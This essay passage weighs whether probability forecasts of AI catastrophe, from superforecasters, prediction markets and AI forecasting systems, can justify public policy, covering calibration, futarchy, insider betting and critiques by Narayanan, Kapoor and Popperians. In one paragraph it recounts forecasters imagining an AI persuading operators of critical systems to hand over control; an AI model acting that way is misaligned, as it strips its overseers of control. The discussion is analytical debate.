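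A good record across many questions also doesn't guarantee that the price on any one of them is accurate. Suppose a market prices 100 sports questions and 100 AI questions at 20%. If 30 of the sports events and 10 of the AI events happen, the total is 40 out of 200, so the market is perfectly calibrated at 20%. Yet its AI prices were twice as high as they should have been. Le found gaps of this kind between real topics. Among events priced at 75 cents, political events happened about 89% of the time and weather events about 69%.

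Chugg pointed out that superforecasters had given Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine only a 15% chance. Shapira answered that this was no failure, because 15% of events given a 15% chance should happen. He was right, but the same defence works for any single forecast other than 0% or 100%. An insurer that acts on a thousand calibrated forecasts of 20% can plan for about 200 losses. A government deciding once whether to restrict AI cannot average its errors over many decisions, so it has to ask whether the forecasters' skill extends to this question.

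Masrani then asked about market prices for the catastrophe that worries Shapira. Shapira said those prices mean little, because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened. Masrani accused him of trusting markets except when he disagrees with their prices. The exception seems fair, since Shapira could name the part of the mechanism that fails. But it weakens his larger argument that the markets' record shows how well Bayesian reasoning works and that his own high estimate comes from the same kind of reasoning. The markets' record comes from thousands of traders correcting one another for money, and nobody has corrected Shapira's estimate in that way.

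### AI forecasters

A report from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while the AI company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A legislator could afford to ask such a system about every clause of a bill if its forecasts were as good as the superforecasters'.

AI systems may now forecast as well as the best human forecasters, at least on short-term questions. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) still found the best language models significantly worse than experts on questions from Metaculus. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On questions drawn from markets and forecasting sites, which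 often need judgement about one-off events, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

The institute warns that it last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although discussion and updating are a large part of what makes superforecasters good. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result.

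Good Judgment also suspects that AI forecasters copy market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked all the forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, none of them, including the superforecaster median, had clearly beaten the market price it was given. A system that repeats the market price is no use for a new policy question without a market.

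Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison that hides the human forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026 it matched a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on 99 questions. The bots finished 1.25 points behind, on a scale where 0 means equal accuracy, compared with 20 points behind a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that by the summer the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be significant.

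The summer contest also showed the limits of pooling. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, much worse than the best ten. Adding weak forecasters had made the pooled forecast less accurate, so a larger panel is better only if the added members have useful knowledge.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours, and it beat systems from four startups. The cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and its questions resolve within about four months. A forecaster who works with one of the competing startups says in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked them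 over several years.

### Hickman's case for forecasts in AI policy

Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the use of forecasts in AI policy against Narayanan and Kapoor. She argues that probabilities let people compare their views when they would otherwise talk past each other. In her example, a sceptic gives existential catastrophe from AI a one-in-a-million chance and a worrier gives it 10%. Both would be more concerned if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which the sceptic gives a 1% chance and the worrier 80%. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe rises sharply, while the worrier's rises only to 10.2% because she already expected the attack.

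Hickman's sceptic raises the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand after an attack, which is inconsistent with the sceptic's other estimates. If catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance overall and the attack has a 1% chance, the chance of catastrophe after an attack can be at most one in 10,000 (one in a million divided by 1%). The error doesn't damage Hickman's argument and even supports it slightly, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only called catastrophe "negligible" and promised to worry more after an attack.

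Hickman also wants forecasters to stake their reputations on their forecasts. If someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, she says, we should discount their assurance that AI is all hype. This test is sensible, but the forecasters with the best general records do poorly on it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. He lists among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, one of a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Some experts told him that these underestimates might be one large miss, since all AI abilities tend to advance together. If so, the forecasters share the error, and pooling their forecasts can't remove it.

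Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a repeat of the XPT might produce different numbers. Hickman replies that forecasts should change as the world does. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and its forecasters soon put the probability at 34%. Their estimate was 45% in late January and rose to 70% overnight on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on February 24, so someone following the forecasts had nearly two weeks' warning. However, changes in a forecast are useful only if events cause them, and Carlsmith's estimate changed with his mood.

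The most practical part of her case is a recommendation to use forecasts alongside scenarios, which doesn't rely on p(doom). She thinks spotting the events that would come before a catastrophe matters more to policymakers than the exact spread of p(doom) figures. Officials could imagine several routes to disaster, choose early signs for each, such as a grid attack or a Chinese seizure of Taiwan's chip factories, and ask forecasters how likely each sign is this year. The answers would be known soon enough to score the forecasts. The forecasts would give a government some warning, although it would still have to judge how much a given sign raises the chance of disaster.

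### Markets in AI events

Traders already bet on AI, though the contracts that have drawn attention concern product launches and company politics. Over a few days in December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. It released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. That is tiny compared with the roughly $24 billion that people traded across all topics on Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026, according to Pew Research. Le's calibration results for Polymarket exclude technology launches, which Le put in a leftover category, so we can infer little about launch prices from the good record of sports prices.

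Some people betting on AI events seem to have inside information. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 digital wallets on events connected with OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). In one case, bets totaling over $309,000 were placed from 13 new wallets in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. The firm infers insider trading from signs such as the age of an account and the size of its bets, which do not prove it. But OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets, and federal prosecutors later charged a Google employee over bets on Polymarket.

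Semafor asked more than 100 companies, law firms and banks about insider trading on prediction markets and found only a handful with explicit policies (*Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets*, 2026). Kalshi has reported suspicious trades to its federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Federal regulators and the states are in conflict over prediction markets, and Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that open trading records help to expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026).

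Insiders push the price towards the truth, which helps anyone who only wants an accurate price. But outsiders who expect to lose to them will stop trading, and an employee who has bet on a late release may be tempted to delay it. The browser bets also came only hours before the launch, too late to help policymakers.

### Futarchy

So far, forecasts have only informed the people who decide, but under Robin Hanson's futarchy, market prices would determine the decision. Suppose a country is considering a law requiring a licence to train the largest AI models.

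1. The legislature chooses a measure of national welfare, say an index from 0 to 100 that combines income, health and safety. Statisticians will publish its value in 2031.
2. An exchange opens two markets in a contract that pays one cent for each point of the index. Trades in the first market count only if the law passes, and trades in the second count only if it doesn't. Otherwise everyone gets their money back.
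3. Traders settle on 64 cents in the first market and 61 cents in the second. Anyone who thinks the law would bring the index down to 58 can sell in the first market at 64. She expects to make 6 cents a contract if the law passes, and she loses nothing if it fails.
4. On a date fixed in advance, the government compares the prices. Since 64 is more than 61, the law passes and the exchange refunds all trades in the second market. If the index stands at 66 in 2031, each contract in the first market pays 66 cents.

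Voters and their representatives would still decide what counts as welfare, and traders would judge only which policy is more likely to deliver it. Traders would lose money when they were wrong, whereas legislators rarely face consequences for their mistakes.

Shapira described a scheme like this in the debate, using a tax cut and economic growth as his example. Chugg objected that it would hand democratic decisions to a class of people who bet on Polymarket. Masrani said that if his car broke down, he would ask a few mechanics to explain the fault rather than average the opinions of 330 million people. The comparison is a little unfair, since people who know nothing about cars have no reason to bet on them. Chugg also conceded that he would take notice of a market full of expert economists. But a price comes without an explanation, so a legislator who voted for the licence law because of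 a three-cent difference could not tell her constituents why it would work.

### Correlation and the effect of a policy

Even an accurate pair of prices might favour the wrong policy. Alexander's example is asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. They may win because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad whoever is in office.

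A made-up example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy is already failing by the election. The Democrats have a 75% chance of winning if it is and a 25% chance if it isn't. Whoever wins, the economy has an 80% chance of being bad in 2027 if it was already failing and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The chance of a bad economy after a Democratic win is then 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. After a Republican win it is 35%. Traders would be right to price the two contracts 30 cents apart, but a voter would be wrong to treat that gap as the effect of who wins.

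The same problem could affect a market on an AI law. If legislators are likely to pass the licence law only after an AI system causes a serious accident, its passage is a sign that the world is more dangerous. Traders might then price the index at 55 with the law and 61 without it, even if the law would do good whether or not an accident had happened.

Hanson replies that the bias arises when decision-makers act on information that traders don't have. If the decision is based only on the prices, at a time announced beforehand, traders learn nothing new from the law's passage. An accident before that date affects both prices, because everyone knows about it whether or not the law passes. Hanson would also let officials and their advisers trade, so that the prices reflect what they know. He has also suggested deciding a small share of cases at random, since a random decision doesn't depend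 on anything else that might affect the outcome. For AI, that could mean rejecting a law at random even though the market expected it to prevent a disaster.

His answer works best for full futarchy, which no country is close to adopting. Shapira also proposed a milder version, in which a president consults the markets before making up his own mind. That version brings the bias back, because the president may act on things that traders don't know, and traders have to guess what his choice would reveal.

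Alexander hopes that AI forecasters could get around the problem. A market needs an observable event to pay out on, but an AI system can answer the same conditional question many times, each time assuming something different about the economy, a war or anything else that might influence both the decision and the result. If the list of these factors is complete enough, any difference in the forecast when only the policy changes is the policy's effect. At least one company tries something like this. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing such forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. About a year earlier, it had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

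## The objection that the numbers lack the justification public policy needs

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that officials who act on someone's probability must be able to explain it to the public, and that the forecaster has to supply the explanation. A bookmaker can quote odds without giving reasons because nobody is forced to bet, but people have to obey restrictions that a government bases on a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for their evidence. They want readers to do the same with estimates of extinction from AI.

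They largely agree with Scott Alexander that people can put probabilities on one-off events, and they think forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision-makers. But they argue that the existing estimates are too poorly supported to justify costly public measures, though they admit this could change, at least in theory.

In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of his podcast Doom Debates, Liron Shapira attributed the argument to "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". He overlooked that someone can follow Bayes' theorem perfectly and still have no justification to offer a company that loses its business because of her credence.

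### What a government owes the people it restricts

The argument starts from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A law that enforced one church's doctrine would violate this principle. Narayanan and Kapoor think a law based on p(doom) would too, especially if it burdened some people much more than others. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly for anyone to run and modify. Companies that rely on open models would ask why they should give them up for a speculative risk. Quoting Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% wouldn't answer them, because experts disagree so widely.

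Applied strictly, the principle would rule out many ordinary government decisions. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, recount that President Obama ordered the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound although one senior official put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95% and another at 60%. Governments also regulate banks even though, as Friedman and Zeckhauser point out, any estimate of the risk of another global financial crisis within a decade relies heavily on speculation.

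Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept a looser version. They would let policymakers use forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, partly because preparing for job losses is less drastic than stopping AI development and so doesn't require forecasts that every reasonable person would accept. On this reading, the more drastic a measure is, the better its justification has to be. A duty to report serious accidents would need much less justification than a ban on training large models.

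The principle also has trouble with risks that one person imposes on another. Suppose a company wants to open a chemical plant, and its neighbours have reasonable but disputed grounds for thinking that the plant could explode. If the state blocks the plant, it limits the company's freedom because of a belief the company can reasonably reject, but if it allows the plant, it exposes the neighbours to danger because of the company's belief that the plant is safe, which they can reasonably reject. AI developers and everyone else are in much the same position as the company and its neighbours.

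Leaving the decision to private companies doesn't avoid the problem of legitimacy either. The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks for handling catastrophic risks, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticizes these for coming from "internal design rather than democratic deliberation". Forecasts are already used in such decisions. In a discussion titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their systems and advised senior US national security officials, but can't share many of the details. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, this private advice is worse than a published p(doom), because citizens can't inspect the reasons at all.

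### Past cases

A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past events. This works well for car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, which is still accurate enough to set a premium. Finding similar events is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock's example is Greece leaving the euro, which no country had done by 2015. He suggested comparing it to failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such comparisons help with geopolitics, but think that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the record. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of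 it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, although there have been several close calls since. She quotes James Acton, who compares forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today to forecasting a modern US presidential election from the results before 1804. Acton still thinks officials should try, because they learn from asking how a particular event, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds. This is a good reason for officials to make estimates, but it doesn't show that such an estimate could justify a costly law to the people who would pay for it.

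The difficulty also affects those who think the risk is tiny. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that anyone who assigns a probability to a one-off event has a reference class problem, even if the probability is only a credence. Someone who calls the risk negligible because earlier technologies didn't kill everyone has also chosen a reference class, with no better proof that it is the right one.

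### The asteroid comparison

A forecaster with a reliable theory doesn't need past cases. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and the probability follows from that.

Few real situations are so tidy, but Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception among the risks of extinction, the impact of a large asteroid. Scientists estimate it in four steps:

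1. They count small impacts, of which they have observed thousands, and work out how often impacts of each energy occur.
2. They extend this relationship to much larger impacts that nobody has observed.
3. They calculate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies for a long time and destroy agriculture around the world. This step uses data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics.
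4. They read off how often an impact of at least that energy should occur.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 impacts a year release more than one unit of energy, one a year releases more than 10 units, and one every ten years releases more than 100. Each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts ten times rarer. If it takes 100 million units to destroy agriculture, such an impact should occur once every 10 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in 100,000. If the threshold is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the chance is between one in 10,000 and one in a million. A sceptic who recounts the impacts or challenges the dust calculation can work out how much her objection changes the answer.

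Nobody can draw such a curve for AI. Researchers could count small AI accidents, but they wouldn't know how to extend the curve to catastrophes. A large asteroid impact is a bigger version of a small one, but losing control of a superintelligent system may be a different kind of event from a chatbot's mistake. The closest thing to a theory is about when AI will match human abilities. Several forecasters assume that AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if researchers knew the exact date, they still wouldn't know whether people could control the result.

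Hickman thinks a solid case for a very unlikely event is less useful for decisions than many speculative cases for a larger risk. She is right that a government shouldn't put asteroids ahead of AI just because the asteroid calculation is better. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't say that it should; they object to restricting people because of the speculative cases.

Malcolm Sharpe, a commenter on the essay, noticed another difference. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, and governments can use that figure to decide whether to prepare. If the estimate assumed a successful deflection, it would be close to zero, and a government might wrongly conclude that it need not prepare. AI risk has no natural figure of this kind, because people create the risk, and making a system do what its users want is part of making a good product. A forecaster can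 still compare two stated policies, so Sharpe's conclusion that probabilities are useless for AI risk goes too far. A bare p(doom) is less useful to a government than such a comparison because, like the 2.6% estimate that Harms criticized, it includes a guess about how people will respond to the danger.

### Personal judgement

If a forecaster has neither past cases nor a theory to base an estimate on, she can only ask people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where estimates of extinction from AI differed by a factor of 100 or more even after months of discussion.

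Narayanan and Kapoor were even less impressed by the participants' written reasons. Some forecasters imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or leaving Earth alone because it could find more resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

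A good track record might make up for missing reasons, and they accept that it does in geopolitics. But they wouldn't change their minds about aliens if someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year. They also calculate that no realistic track record would show that a forecaster overestimates very small risks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk, advises people to allow for the chance that their own assessment is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this reasonable, but no model can calculate the probability that it is itself mistaken, so anyone who follows the advice has to guess. The same is true of estimates of asteroid risk, but in that case anyone who suspects a mistake in the dust calculation can look for it.

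Cosmos Institute likewise asks whether evidence can show that an estimate is wrong. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt used parish records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the records would have shown his mistake. If an epidemiologist had said in early 2020 that Covid-19 killed 10% of the people it infected instead of 1%, hospital data would soon have shown the error. Only the catastrophe itself could show that an estimate of p(doom) was wrong in this way.

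*Not Even Wrong* observes that governments fund preparations for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one, and can begin with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. It doesn't conclude that they should ignore the risk from AI. If governments can reasonably prepare for a pandemic without a reliable number, the lack of one for AI doesn't settle whether restrictions are justified.

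### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates of AI risk are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easier to believe that AI could end in disaster. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a strong interest in existential risk. People who already worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a high p(doom) has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment to the cause.

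They refer readers to *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), a study by their Princeton colleague Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors. Ahmed and her co-authors argue that the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold together an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In the typical path they describe, a computer science student joins a campus group that reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Money helped the community grow, particularly 2022 grants from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed until his exchange collapsed.

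In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and her colleagues also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. They propose that safety researchers publish their materials and be required to disclose adversarial test results, so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

All this is a good reason to discount agreement within the community, but it is weaker evidence that the shared opinion is wrong. If a few people had discovered a real danger early, they would probably also have set up forums, recruited students and looked for donors, so the existence of such a community has a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

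Selection can also lower risk estimates. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone mostly don't go into building it, just as vegans don't go into factory farming. A survey of developers would therefore miss some of the most worried people, and those it reached would often have careers that depend on believing the work is acceptable. Top forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to exaggerate what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates but find them less persuasive.

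*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) also supports a higher estimate of the probability of doom. It examines a model in which humanity survives if any one of several layers of protection holds. Grossi argues that if someone has no reason to favour one outcome over another, the dependence between the layers makes doom more probable than it first appears.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about scoring rules is less convincing. They think a forecaster who is unsure of the risk should report a figure towards the top of her range, because the logarithmic rule so heavily penalizes a forecast that is too low. Their footnote explains that the rules reward her for reporting the mean of her range, although the median might be closer to what she "really" believes. Suppose she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3.4%. The mean is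 the correct number for calculating expected losses, because she gives one chance in three to a risk of 10%. Reporting it therefore doesn't exaggerate the risk, though a report should mention the gap between the two figures because it shows how uncertain she is.

Critics have a stronger case about later tournaments. The XPT rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, and now that its medians are public, future participants can start from them. Their estimates might then converge without any new evidence, and a legislator could easily mistake this for growing agreement about the facts.

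The numbers can also mislead policymakers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call techno-optimist. They argue that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears, so everyone might as well drop the numbers.

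Khan's remark also supports the opposite conclusion. If her 15% was the chance that everyone would die, the expected loss would be 1.2 billion lives. If she had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have found out that her optimism included such a risk, or been able to ask whether she had understood the question.

### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor don't discuss possible underestimates because they think the burden of proof is on advocates of restrictions. Those advocates rely on high estimates, so they have to justify the estimates and answer the charge of bias. Low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

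Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Aryeh Englander, another commenter, doesn't see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. He doesn't conclude that governments should restrict AI, but he wants policies that work whether the risk is high or negligible. Hickman similarly asks how much restrictions would increase the risk.

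This seems to be the weakest part of their case. They promised to defend the claim about restrictions in a later essay, but that claim concerns the same unprecedented events, so their objections to p(doom) apply to it as well. A government can use a burden of proof to decide what to do while the facts are unknown, but that doesn't show that the risk is low or that restrictions would increase it.

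Other writers put the burden on the developers. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that governments should investigate urgently and take precautions if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. A sceptic could reject this 1% too, but it is easier to defend than a 1% chance of extinction, because it requires only that the technology might arrive and that nobody could be confident it was safe. The argument leaves open which precautions to take, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it as a reason to fund research but not as a reason to ban open models.

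Speculative warnings may also cause problems before any law passes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue?* that such warnings hinder regulation of the harm AI is already doing. They want policymakers to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people and institutions actually use AI.

### Probability and confidence

Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser to explain why a probability isn't enough for a decision. By "confidence", Friedman and Zeckhauser mean how far an analyst thinks she has a sound basis for her estimate. A jury shouldn't convict someone merely because his guilt is likely. It also needs evidence about him in particular. They distinguish three questions about an estimate:

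- How reliable is the evidence? An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance may have good polls that show a tie, or she may know nothing about the race.
- How much do reasonable people disagree? Climate scientists with detailed models and good data can still reach quite different answers.
- How much would further study change the estimate? This depends on how much time and money is available for the study.

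In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a building in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he had "low confidence" because he couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike because his policy required an imminent threat. The building, a reactor, was also years away from producing material for a bomb, so waiting carried little risk. In the search for bin Laden the evidence was weaker and the analysts disagreed more, but by spring 2011 they could find no way to learn more, and bin Laden might have moved at any time. Obama therefore acted on a less certain judgement than the one Bush had declined to act on.

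Friedman and Zeckhauser tested how much these differences matter to officials. They gave 223 national security professionals at the US National War College three scenarios, including a raid to free hostages. The stated chance that the hostages were in the building was either 60% or 75%, and the researchers randomly varied the answers to the three questions about confidence. All of these details affected the officials' judgements. The reliability of the evidence mattered most when they judged how hard the decision would be to defend in public, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what a government needs. The effect of reliability on their support for the action narrowly missed statistical significance.

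The officials' willingness to wait, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.3 when the analysts agreed and expected to learn nothing more. It rose to 5.0 when the analysts disagreed but still expected to learn nothing more, and to more than 5.1 whenever further study might change the estimate. The officials were responding to short written scenarios with fairly high probabilities, so their answers are only a rough guide to how officials would treat a 1% chance of extinction.

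Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of AI risk do badly on the first two questions, and it is hard to disagree. The third question gives their objection less support. Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that estimates about the most speculative matters, such as whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, often do best on it, because more study is unlikely to change anyone's mind in time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that little evidence could change people's beliefs about extinction from AI. If so, the poor quality of the estimates is no reason to wait for better ones. Waiting makes more sense if research or early accidents could change the estimates within a few years and the danger is further off than that.

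Policymakers can also ask experts for something other than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic AI risk and that expert judgement may be the best available, but recommends that experts express their uncertainty in other ways.

Whichever form the experts use, officials may not handle it well. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. Most were far too sure of themselves, and especially prone to believing things that turned out to be false. Two minutes of training made them significantly more accurate. The officials' tendency to believe false things supports Narayanan and Kapoor's fear that governments will act on threats that aren't real, but Friedman could measure that tendency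 and the effect of training only by comparing the officials' stated judgements with the facts.

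## The objection from Popper and Deutsch that future knowledge cannot be forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a government acting on a probability of extinction from AI if someone could justify that probability. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, following Popper and Deutsch, think no one can justify one. They defended this view against Liron Shapira in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024).

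Shapira began by asking Chugg and Masrani for their p(doom). Chugg declined to give one because his answer would be a hunch that changed from day to day. Masrani said he refuses on principle to put numbers on his beliefs. He compared AI doom to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven; the Mayan apocalypse, which some people expected in 2012; and Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. He does worry about autonomous weapons and face recognition, and Chugg worries about nuclear war.

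### Conjecture and criticism

Popper's theory of knowledge, critical rationalism, holds that people learn by guessing how the world works and then looking for mistakes in their guesses. Chugg compares this process to a child learning to ride a bicycle by trial and error. Evidence can eliminate a theory but never establish one. For example, a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which a thousand white swans would not prove.

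Most Bayesians would agree with Popper that evidence never makes a theory certain, but Popper also denied that evidence makes a theory more probable. Einstein had predicted that the sun's gravity would bend starlight, and astronomers observed the effect during an eclipse in May 1919. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual Bayesian view that a successful prediction should raise our confidence in a theory, and raise it more if the result was surprising. Someone who gave Einstein's theory a 10% chance and the bending a 20% chance should now give the theory 50%, because the theory implied the result and 10% divided by 20% is 50%. For Popper, Einstein's theory had only survived a severe test that Newton's had failed. That was a good reason to prefer it but not to think it more probable, since Newton's theory had also passed its tests for two centuries.

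Shapira says he holds many hypotheses at once and shifts weight between them as evidence comes in. Masrani drops a hypothesis when there is enough evidence against it, and revives it only if he finds a new reason to. He asked Shapira where the hypotheses come from. Shapira cited Solomonoff induction, an idealized procedure that considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives shorter programs higher priors. No computer could carry it out. Chugg objected that real people have to think of an idea before they can give it a probability, and that a new idea upsets all the probabilities they have already assigned. Masrani admitted that he can't explain where ideas come from either, and said that anyone who could would have worked out how to build human-level AI.

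### Forecasting discoveries

Popper's best-known argument about the future is in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking the belief, which he found in Marx among others, that history follows laws from which we can predict its course. The core of the argument has three steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
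3. Nobody can therefore predict the course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. Anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated this with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel. When his friends ask what a wheel is, he has to describe the rim, the spokes and the axle, and in doing so he invents it.

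The argument seems to fit AI especially well. Whether AI causes extinction depends on what researchers discover about building and controlling powerful systems, and they have not made most of those discoveries yet.

However, we can forecast that a discovery will happen without knowing its content. I can be almost sure that somebody will solve tomorrow's crossword, although I don't know any of the answers. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is eventually approved, so an investor can give a new drug about a 10% chance of approval without knowing what its trials will find. Popper himself ruled out predictions of history only so far as new knowledge might affect the outcome, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

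A Popperian could reply that the record of past drugs is useful only while companies develop drugs in much the same way, and that a discovery could suddenly make it useless. This is true, and it helps explain why reference classes for technology go out of date. But applied to AI, the objection is that no suitable record exists, which Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued without relying on Popper. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance is describing how she would bet without knowing what researchers will discover. Popper's argument gives her a reason to treat the 5% as tentative, but it doesn't show that she can't have a credence.

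The argument also counts against confident reassurance about AI. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If we can't foresee discoveries, we can't foresee that researchers will learn to control advanced AI in time, or that they will fail to build it.

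Shapira asked his guests to imagine humanity spending the next hundred years crossing a bridge, and to say whether the bridge was solid or rickety. Masrani called it solid and didn't think it would collapse. He accepted that he would have answered differently on the worst night of the Cuban missile crisis. His optimism depends on future knowledge as much as Shapira's pessimism does, so he can't use Popper's argument against that pessimism without giving up his own optimism. Chugg was more careful and wanted to discuss each danger separately.

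### Bold theories are improbable

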